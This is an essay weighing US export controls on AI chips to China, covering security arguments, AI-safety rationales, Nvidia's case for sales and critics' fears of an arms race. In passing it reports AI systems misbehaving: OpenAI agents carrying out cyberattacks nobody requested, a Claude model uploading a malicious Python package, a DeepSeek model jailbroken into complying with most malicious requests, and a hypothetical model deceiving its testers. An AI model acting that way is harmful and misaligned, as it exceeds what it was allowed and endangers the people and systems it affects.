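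In late 2025 Nvidia's newest generation was Blackwell, the H200 was one generation behind and the A100 was two behind. If the rule had been to stay two generations ahead, Nvidia could have sold China the A100 freely, and the H200 as soon as Blackwell had a successor. The actual rules have kept the limit just below the A100's performance score since 2022, so each new American generation widens the gap between the best chips Americans can buy and the best China can buy without a licence.

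Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was a step back towards the sliding scale. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* opposes such sales. It says supporters of the sales argue that American dominance is safe because Nvidia makes more advanced chips for the United States. Sullivan thinks the H200 should have stayed off limits.

The new goal of the largest possible lead also made success harder to judge. Under the old goal, officials could check whether China was two generations behind and relax the rules if it was. The new goal has no point at which they could do that. Supporters can call the controls a success as long as any gap remains, and argue for stricter rules if it narrows.

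Feith says the controls are working because Chinese companies complain of shortages and go to great lengths to smuggle chips. Those are good signs that the controls hinder Chinese developers, but they do not show that the United States has gained a military or commercial advantage. Sullivan similarly says in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that the controls have given the United States a huge advantage in computing power, but that it is too early to know how far this will become a lasting advantage in AI.

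In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) proposes three other tests, all based on results: how well China can make chips, how sophisticated its AI models are, and what share of the world's AI infrastructure it supplies.

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now doubts them. He thinks a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. McGuire replied that an 18-to-24-month lead would outweigh any Chinese advantage in adoption, and that the controls will hurt China more as leading models need more chips.

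### Where the argument stops

The main objection to the security case is that it could justify banning almost anything. Better batteries, lorries, phones and weather forecasts also help armies fight. If military usefulness is enough reason to restrict a product, and the goal is the largest possible lead, it is hard to say what the United States should keep selling to China. The controls have grown since they began in 2022, which gives this worry some support. They first covered chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS has since added high-bandwidth memory and, in November 2026, chips bound for data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

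Sullivan describes his approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. When The Wire China's interviewer suggested that this conflicted with seeking the largest possible lead, he said the lead mattered only for a small set of high-end products with serious military uses. China could still buy many other chips for gaming and consumer electronics. Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, also said the government did not want to be "more restrictive than necessary", Export Compliance Daily reported.

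In 2023, BIS added another limit, saying the controls covered "key gateway items" that China needs but does not make itself. On that principle, a control loses its purpose once China can make an equivalent product. Sullivan also believes a narrow policy kept China's retaliation manageable, because it showed Beijing that the United States could do more but had chosen not to. China retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

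These replies distinguish an AI chip from a lorry battery, but they do not settle where the limit on chips should be. Ordinary chips improve every year, so a fixed performance limit gradually covers more of them. BIS can prevent that by raising the limit, but doing so gives up some of the US lead. The agency has promised to review its limits regularly, but the goal of a lead "as large as possible" gives it no guide to when to raise them.

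Three of the four claims do not require belief in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The PLA is already trying to buy AI tools and adopting civilian models, and the Chinese state already uses AI for surveillance. The fourth claim does not require this belief either if the advantage is only a strong position in a large industry. But the case for making the lead as large as possible depends much more on AI becoming far more powerful, as McGuire and his colleagues expected in 2022.

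## The case for controls as an AI safety measure

People who worry about an AI catastrophe expect AI to become far more powerful, and their fears go beyond what China might do with it. A very capable system could escape human control or help a small group build a biological weapon, whichever country trained it.

Withholding chips from China does not make any model safer. Supporters argue that it gives people a better chance of making models safe, for four reasons:

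- A larger lead gives the leading developers time to test their models.
- If fewer companies have large amounts of compute, fewer can cause a disaster.
- A rival that is losing has a reason to accept a mutual pause.
- Controls slow China down without speeding the United States up, as a subsidy for American companies would.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, makes several of these arguments. It describes two ways the competition with China could go by 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and the balance of military power.

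In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the United States stops chip smuggling, keeps Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, and disrupts distillation of American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the scenario Anthropic fears, the United States leaves these routes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The company put the lead in May 2026 at "at least several months". It does not show how it arrived at the figure of 12 to 24 months. The US government has since restricted one of the three routes, renting chips abroad, with its November rule on remote access.

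Most of the paper is about repression and military power. Its safety argument is that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without careful testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate them.

In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI will probably fall within those years. If so, the controls need to work only for a short time, and it matters less that China may eventually make its own chips.

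Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain if they fell behind. In a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, its head of national security policy said American hardware should not power Chinese data centres, either to help them reach the frontier (the most capable models of the day) or "to compete with U.S. companies". *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the May paper ill-timed and complained that it did not advocate dialogue. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but it expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

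### Time to test

The argument about time depends on the assumption that developers skimp on safety because they fear being overtaken. Suppose a company is 18 months ahead of its nearest rival and finds that its new model deceives the people testing it. It can spend six months fixing the problem and still be a year ahead. If its lead were only two months, the same fix would leave it four months behind.

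In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten estimates how much safety regulation the United States could adopt and still keep its lead. Writing before Trump opened the way for sales of the H200, he puts the American advantage in compute at ten to one, which he considers worth one to two years. The safety laws under discussion at the time mostly required large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they found. He guesses that testing might cost $25 million, while training a future model might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would raise the total cost of the laws to about 1 percent of training costs. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1 percent.

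A 2 percent cost would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 to one. If a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, and compute grows at a steady rate, the lead would shrink by three to six days. Selling China advanced chips would shrink it much more. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection that such sales could cut the advantage to about two to one, which by the same conversion would leave a lead of four to seven months.

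His figures make a good case that the United States could adopt testing and reporting rules and keep its lead, but they do not show that it could do so while slowing down substantially. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). A delay that long would use up the whole 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, unless China slowed down too. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees the same conflict and objects to slowing down at all. A government that wants the largest possible lead has the same reason to object.

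The controls also affect only the gap between American and Chinese companies. If Anthropic were 18 months ahead of DeepSeek but two weeks ahead of OpenAI, it would still be under pressure to hurry. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, but he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

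### Have American developers spent the lead on safety?

The best example of a company using its lead this way is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic, this let Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a rival had already released an equally capable model to everyone, attackers would have had the same capabilities during that month.

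In November Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects that include alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

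On a favourable reading, American companies have begun to use their lead to slow down at the right time. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Others in the industry at least say they agree. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that within a day of Amodei's September proposal to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed it.

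Sceptics think companies are racing each other and have given up very little. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. In a post reproduced in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release an earlier model, but warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that its process for making such decisions "is breaking down".

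Anthropic may also have given up little by holding back. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut, which followed a share sale that raised $81 billion. The shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

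Six weeks is about a ninth of a 12-month lead, or almost a quarter of a six-month one. The United States as a whole has used up less of its lead than that, because the American lead shrinks only if Anthropic's American rivals slow down too. When Gangwar wrote on 1 December, it was still unclear whether any of them would.

There is also little sign that the chip controls caused the delay. Amodei called for a slowdown two months after Anthropic said, in July 2026, that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. If a comfortable lead were what makes developers careful, Anthropic should have become more careful as its lead grew. Amodei gave two reasons, neither about China: AI was getting better at building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out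 cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Fear of the models seems to have mattered more than confidence about China, though this is only one company.

The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about how much of their lead the companies have used. Mythos Preview is still an example of what a lead makes possible, and that kind of release would have been less useful in a closer race.

### Fewer companies that could cause a disaster

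A second argument for controls is that they limit the number of companies with enough compute to build a dangerous model. The risk grows with that number, because a single careless company could cause an accident or decide to release such a model.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends calling the controls a safety measure against Zilan Qian, who had argued that the label makes it harder to work with Chinese researchers on safety. The essay compares the controls to nuclear policy. It argues that it is best to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons while also working with them on reactor safety and waste, but that stopping the spread of weapons matters more if only one is possible.

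But the author accepts much of Qian's complaint. Export controls create winners, who have chips, and losers, who do not. People may agree that only a few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who those few should be. American researchers often assume it should be the United States and its allies, and are then surprised when Chinese colleagues do not want to help.

How much the controls reduce risk depends on how many developers remain. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta and xAI could train leading models, and that DeepSeek might be joining them. If each of the six had the same small chance of causing a disaster, removing DeepSeek would cut the total risk by only about a sixth.

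The argument is stronger if Chinese developers are more dangerous than American ones, and Anthropic offers some evidence that they are:

- As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. None had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
- A US government testing centre used a common technique for getting around safeguards on one of DeepSeek's models. The model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.
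- Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights, which allows anyone to remove the safeguards.

These figures are about misuse, where the difference looks large. They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, and the incidents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 happened at American companies. Besides the attacks by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software, as Gangwar recounts. The concern about published weights may also fade, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private.

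Even *Export Controls Are AI Safety* leaves open whether China's frontier models need limiting yet, because current models seem well below the level that would make them dangerous. Mythos Preview's hacking ability is evidence against that judgement. The essay suggests blocking chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The United States would keep physical control of the chips while holding Chinese developers back less. The US rule of November 2026 restricted remote access instead.

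### Something to trade with Beijing

Some supporters want the controls partly so that the United States can later offer to lift them in exchange for a mutual pause in AI development. They argue that China will accept a pause only if it prefers one to continuing the race, which it won't if it expects to win. If a chip shortage makes it expect to lose, a pause that also binds the United States becomes attractive. On this view, lifting the controls before negotiating would weaken China's incentive to agree, like disarming before negotiating an arms treaty.

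Anthropic makes a looser version of this argument. It expects a large lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Alexander also says that location verification would help stop smuggling now and could help monitor an international pause later.

But the same reasoning applies to the United States, which gains less from a pause the further ahead it is. If its lead is large enough to make China willing to negotiate, Washington could decide that it does not need a deal.

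Export controls are useful as a bargaining chip only if the United States is willing to trade them away. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The United States would then be asking China to slow down while keeping it short of chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

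So far the United States has used chip sales to seek rare-earth magnets and revenue, but has not traded them for progress on AI safety. Some progress has occurred without such a trade. Amodei welcomes steps the White House took in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The controls evidently did not prevent those steps, but nothing suggests that the controls led to them.

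### Slowing only one side

Governments can also extend a lead by subsidising their own companies, but that brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose American companies will build a dangerous system in January 2029 and Chinese companies will follow in July. A subsidy that lets the American companies finish six months earlier doubles the lead to a year, but gives safety researchers six months less to work. A control that delays China by six months produces the same lead without shortening the researchers' time.

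This works only if the chips kept from China do not go to American developers. When factories are already making as many chips as they can, any chip that Nvidia does not sell in China is available to another buyer. The January 2026 rule on the H200 reflects this by protecting American orders. Export controls therefore work partly like a subsidy for other buyers during a shortage, but not when Nvidia would respond to losing Chinese sales by making fewer chips.

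Alexander counts the extra American chips as an advantage of the controls. He compares selling chips to China with selling rockets to Russia during the space race, when the United States could not have used any rocket it sold. But he says he is taking the race as given for the sake of argument. Someone who wants as much time as possible before anyone builds a dangerous system would count faster American progress as a disadvantage of the controls.

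## The case for selling American chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks some chip sales to China help the United States, whereas Alexander's comparison with rockets treats every sale as a loss. Huang believes a total ban would push China to build up its own chip industry faster, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He would rather Chinese companies bought their AI chips from Nvidia than from Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI in 2025, have also favoured looser controls.

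In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He also said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Selling older chips to China fits both principles. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had shipped Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, so the H200 is now two generations behind. That gap would have been enough to allow its sale under the older American policy of staying a couple of generations ahead.

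A few commentators go further than Huang and doubt that the sales pose any security problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, asks what global market competition has to do with national security, and concludes that Washington is protecting American economic dominance. But the Chinese military has requested Nvidia chips, which is evidence that more than market share is at stake.

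### How sales could keep China dependent

The case for selling has five steps:

1. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them. Most of that software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which does not run on Huawei's processors. A company that changes supplier has to rewrite and retest its code, and its engineers have to learn new tools.
2. Huawei sells fewer chips at home. It earns less to spend on the next design, and it hears from fewer demanding customers about what needs fixing.
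3. Huawei then has less to offer abroad, because its chips improve more slowly and fewer programmers know how to use them.
4. Nvidia earns the money instead and can spend it on research.
5. The United States keeps a supply that it can cut off in a crisis.

Lutnick described the aim more bluntly in a 2025 television interview. He said the United States would sell China chips that were "not even our third-best" so that Chinese developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software built on them.

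Huang cites 5G mobile networks as a precedent. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He fears that controls give Huawei a protected home market in which to build up its scale, technology and standards. Huawei did become one of the world's largest suppliers of 5G equipment. But Ericsson and Nokia were selling network equipment in China while it grew, so foreign competition in its home market did not stop it.

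Nvidia's own sales are better evidence for Huang. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out, and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026)). Some independent analysts also think the controls have backfired. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay otherwise hostile to Trump's AI policy, considers the controls at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back. It points to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, and argues that either DeepSeek managed without American chips, so China does not need them, or it got them anyway, so the controls do not work. But DeepSeek could also have used Nvidia chips that were legal when it bought them, such as the H800, and might have done better with more.

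The second step also works only if Huawei is short of customers. If it is short of parts, as McGuire's account of its memory shortage suggests, it will sell every chip it can make whether or not Nvidia competes. H200 sales would then add to China's computing power and take little business from Huawei. Huang could answer that developers' habits matter more than this year's sales, since developers who learn Huawei's tools during a shortage may never return to Nvidia's.

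Another problem with the fifth step is that a careful buyer will avoid relying on a supply that Washington can cut off. Chinese companies saw this danger in 2025, during the brief ban on the H20. A cut-off also leaves China with the chips it has already received. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, argued in its *AI Safety Newsletter #62* in 2025 that renting chips to Chinese users would give the United States more leverage than selling them, because it could revoke access. Since November 2026, large deals of that kind in data centres abroad have also needed a licence.

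The case for selling also depends on how soon AI becomes much more powerful. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note that compares dealmaking with strict enforcement, treats recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) as central to the debate. A sale adds to China's computing power at once, but any damage to Huawei builds up over years. Waiting for that damage makes sense only to people who think superintelligence is far off.

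### China's reluctance to buy

The main reply to Huang is that the Chinese government does not intend to depend on Nvidia, whatever Washington allows. In *US-China*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors (2026) accuses Huang and others of failing to grasp how determined Xi Jinping is to make China less dependent on the rest of the world. This policy is older than the chip controls. According to Phenomenal World, China began an aggressive push for self-sufficiency after the United States abandoned a Pacific trade agreement in 2017.

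Chinese officials have since discouraged purchases of both chips that Trump cleared for sale. In the summer of 2025, soon after he allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator urged companies to suspend their orders. Officials had reportedly found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. It recalled how British warships forced China to accept opium imports in the nineteenth century. Nvidia reportedly began to halt production of the H20.

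A few weeks later the regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. The ban cannot have held completely, because Nvidia was still selling less advanced chips in China in 2026.

The H200 sold little better. By the time Trump agreed to its sale, Beijing had switched to promoting chips from Huawei and other domestic companies. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, which means less than $1 billion. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year. China's restrictions on the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, suggest that officials had not turned down the H20 only to hold out for something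 better.

In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, although it still had the US government's approval. Huang was out of office at the time, having resigned in a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under investigation for diverting chips. He returned 11 days after resigning, at Trump's urging. Chinese investors welcomed him back, but state-backed media renewed their calls for self-reliance, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

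Nvidia answers that China did depend on American chips until Washington intervened. "We were competing just fine," Huang said of the years before the controls. In May 2025 he told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". On this view, the controls caused China's shift to domestic chips, so the shift does not prove that China would have made it anyway.

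Nvidia's 95 percent share is good evidence of what Chinese companies preferred, but weaker evidence of what their government wanted. The government already wanted to replace foreign chips but had not persuaded companies to buy worse ones. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch. Huang may be right that the controls sped up the switch to Chinese chips, but lifting them would not necessarily reverse it, because Chinese buyers now know that the US government can stop sales by sending a letter.

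Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, as smuggling and renting abroad show. But their government can let them buy the chips until Huawei catches up, then stop them. The United States would then have supplied the computing power without getting the dependence on American chips it hoped for.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia would profit from the policy it recommends. On an earnings call on 28 May 2025, Huang estimated China's entire AI market at $50 billion and said it was "effectively closed" to American industry. Phenomenal World puts China's expected AI spending in 2025 at $98 billion. The US government would also gain, since its 25 percent tariff on $50 billion of chips would raise $12.5 billion.

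Nvidia needs the Chinese market less than it once did. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than twice Huang's 2025 figure for all of China. For the next quarter it forecast total revenue of about $130 billion, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

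Nvidia's finances weaken the claim that Chinese sales would pay for American research. Its operating expenses in the October quarter, which include research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion. It returned about three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders through buybacks and dividends. Nvidia can expand its research without China, so extra revenue from Chinese sales would probably go mostly to shareholders.

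Revenue from China's AI chip market may matter more to Nvidia's Chinese rivals than to Nvidia, because they have no comparable profits from AI chips. If the market were protected, its $50 billion in sales could pay for research they could not otherwise afford. They would lose some of that revenue if Nvidia returned, although the Chinese government could replace it with subsidies.

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to check what it says about its own sales, but it does not make the company's argument wrong. Some cloud companies and AI developers that support the controls would also gain from them.

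Huang used to say with certainty that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China. When House members questioned him on 1 December, he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Two days later he told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Investigators had not established any diversion when the hearings began, but a policy of selling China only certain chips depends on knowing where the others go.

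### Selling to everyone else

The United States can promote its AI in other countries without selling advanced chips to China. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of the American AI stack. ML Strategies' *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* quotes one of the order's aims, which is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, accepts that the government should control the most advanced chips but does not want American companies to miss the chance to supply the world.

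Many supporters of the China controls agree with this part of the case. Ryan Fedasiuk, for example, wants tighter limits on lithography machines in China, but argues in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026) that the United States should export its computing power, "just not to China". *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that Washington finance computing infrastructure abroad, help other countries adopt American AI, and negotiate trade agreements that encourage the use of American cloud companies under strong security standards. GovAI presents these measures as a complement to the controls on China.

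Dependence is more likely in these countries because few of them have a domestic supplier like Huawei. An essay in Phenomenal World cites a warning by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, that AI becomes embedded in critical systems and is then expensive to replace. It presents this as a reason for poorer countries to be wary, since a supplier they cannot leave can charge them more.

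Sacks and the administration argued that the GAIN AI Act would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers, particularly Chinese ones. The administration said that putting American customers first, as the act required, would burden those buyers, and in September 2025 Sacks urged senators to drop it. Nvidia also lobbied against the act, although its requirement was close to Huang's principle that America should get the best chips first.

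Promoting chip exports can conflict with keeping chips from China when a foreign buyer might pass them on. A multibillion-dollar deal to supply the United Arab Emirates drew scrutiny within the US government for this reason. In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The requirement makes diversion harder, but it also makes buying American chips slower and less certain.

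Huang argues that Huawei could use its earnings in China to pay for expansion into these other markets. In the short run, however, American sales to China might help Huawei export. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so it has few to spare for buyers in Malaysia or Brazil. If Chinese customers could buy H200s instead, Huawei could export more of its own chips. Huang's argument will be stronger once Huawei can meet Chinese demand and still have chips left over.

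## The case against controls from people worried about AI risk

Some opponents of the controls have no commercial interest in chip sales and fear an AI catastrophe as much as many supporters do. They think the controls make a catastrophe more likely by intensifying the rivalry between the United States and China, which build the most capable AI, and making it harder for the two countries to agree on limits.

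### Provoking a race

Sullivan called for the largest possible lead just before the first chip controls. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the two that the US government expected AI to decide the balance of power and meant to develop it first. China's safest response would be to develop AI as fast as it could, and American companies would then cite its efforts as a reason not to slow down.

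*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, develops this worry. It says American policy assumes that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over all others. According to the essay, Chinese officials know about this idea but have probably not worked out its implications, and American policy could lead them to do so. Late in a race, neither government would know how close the other was to AGI, and either might attack the other's data centres to avoid losing. China might also move against Taiwan, whose chip factories American companies depend on.

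McGuire told Mallaby that even before the controls, the Chinese government saw the United States as its main adversary and was working against it in cyberspace and through its intelligence services. If so, Beijing learned little about American intentions from the controls.

Some of the critics' own evidence also counts against the idea that the controls have set off a race to AGI. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) infer from Beijing's reluctance to let its laboratories buy the H200 that China is not racing towards AGI. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, describes Chinese companies in his own essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, as busy spreading cheap, "good enough" AI through the economy. If that description is right, more than three years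 of controls had not provoked the race that the Cairo Review essay warns of.

The controls seem to have pushed China to make its own chips. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that tighter controls are speeding up China's work on its own technology. With its own supply of chips, China could race later if its leaders decided to, and the United States would have less to threaten it with or offer it. The provocation argument is therefore weak as an account of what China has done since 2022, but stronger as a warning about what Chinese leaders might do if they came to believe that AGI was close.

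### Spending trust

*alesziegler's Quick takes*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, argues that chip controls erode the trust needed for an international pause in AI development. The posts favor an immediate pause if superintelligence may be near. A pause would require both leverage and trust, because each government would have to believe that the other was keeping to it. In alesziegler's view, controls add to US leverage over China, but the United States already has plenty through its global power, while there is very little trust on either side.

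The posts also argue that China will not accept weaker AI than the United States has. China's official history teaches that foreign powers exploited the country for a century because it was technologically backward, and its government is determined never to let that happen again. Any pause would therefore have to set the same limit for both countries, and the United States would have to stop and let China catch up. The more the controls widen the American lead, the more the United States would give up by agreeing to a pause. alesziegler suggests this may be why the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

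Graylin uses game theory to explain why trust might matter. In his view, American strategists treat the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. Trust is therefore useless in a single round of that game. He prefers the stag hunt as a model. Two hunters can catch a stag together and each eat for a month, or chase hares separately and each eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

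Suppose a month is four weeks and each hunter thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will hunt the stag. Hunting the stag then brings an average of 4*p* weeks of food, compared with one week from a hare, so it is the better choice when *p* is above 25 percent. If a hostile act lowered *p* from 40 percent to 20 percent, both hunters would hunt hares even though both would have preferred the stag.

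But a country that paused while its rival secretly carried on could lose far more than a lone stag hunter who goes hungry. If the hunter lost ten weeks of food instead of gaining nothing, going for the stag would be worthwhile only when *p* was above 79 percent. In that case a little more goodwill would make no difference, and reliable inspections would matter much more. Graylin himself thinks the security side of the competition still resembles a prisoner's dilemma, though one that the two countries play repeatedly.

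Supporters of the controls reply that the diplomatic damage has already been done. The United States has restricted chips since 2022, and Chinese leaders formed their opinion of the policy long ago. They argue that lifting the controls now would give up the US advantage without winning back China's trust.

alesziegler answers that undoing a hostile act restores some trust, though less than never having committed it. When Trump partly reversed his "Liberation Day" tariffs, financial markets partly recovered, even though he had shown that he might change his mind again. Relations between China and the United States also recovered from the Korean War, in which their armies fought each other, to the point where Washington granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000.

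The Korean example covers about half a century, so it doesn't reassure people who expect superintelligence soon. Investors can also sell again the next day if Trump changes his mind, while a government that has halted its most advanced AI work cannot easily recover the lost time. The H200 decision gives little reason to expect more, since Trump asked for nothing on AI safety in return and Beijing did not welcome the chips.

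The supporters' reply is therefore a good argument against easing the controls in the hope of goodwill, but a poor argument for adding new ones. Washington is still adding controls, and each addition can do damage beyond what has already been done.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely an international agreement is, compared with a future in which safety depends on a secure American lead, and whether easing controls would change the odds of an agreement. In the forum exchange, a supporter of the controls thought an agreement was much less likely than a future that depends on an American lead, and doubted that easing controls would help. alesziegler disagreed on both points but conceded that controls make sense for anyone whose main hope is an American lead.

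The same author, alesziegler, makes another objection that would apply even if superintelligence were a century away. Governments usually reserve heavy trade restrictions for pariah states such as Russia, and fear of such restrictions discourages countries from attacking their neighbours. By restricting chips, which alesziegler compares to steel or oil, the United States treated China partly as a pariah although it had attacked nobody, and so weakened its incentive to remain peaceful. Supporters answer that countries routinely refuse to sell rivals fighter jets, nuclear technology and satellite parts. This answer is incomplete, because AI chips have far more civilian uses than fighter jets. But the causal chain from chip controls to a future war is long and speculative, and alesziegler has even less confidence in this argument than in the one about trust.

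### Containing China and talking to it

Sebastian Mallaby doubts that agreements need much trust. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, he recalled that the United States made nuclear deals with the Soviet Union although it had little reason to trust Khrushchev. He thinks the problem with the controls is instead that they make an enemy of the country whose help Washington most needs.

Mallaby worries most about criminals and terrorists using AI. If a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, anyone could use it for cyberattacks, and a later model might help someone make a biological weapon. American rules alone cannot prevent that. In his podcast debate with McGuire, he argued that the Biden administration had to choose in 2022 between keeping AI from China and recruiting China to keep it from everyone else, because China would not help while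 the United States was depriving it of chips.

McGuire said officials had considered working with China and rejected the idea. They thought the United States could achieve a large lead in AI, and that managing AI jointly would be far riskier than keeping that lead. They also doubted that China would cooperate in good faith. According to McGuire, Chinese officials think the United States used arms control to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

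He also thinks rivals can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. During the Cold War, the United States quietly worked with the Soviet Union on electronic locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* similarly argues that the US government and the think tank RAND can work on controls while METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, lead the engagement with Chinese developers. Some of that engagement, such as work on companies' safety frameworks, succeeded while the controls were in force.

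This is a good answer for technical work, such as METR discussing testing methods with a Chinese company, although the essay concedes that controls hamper engagement somewhat. It is less convincing for the agreement Mallaby wants, because only the US government can promise to limit American AI, and that government also enforces the controls. At talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials reportedly refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the chip controls, according to the article *MAD problem*.

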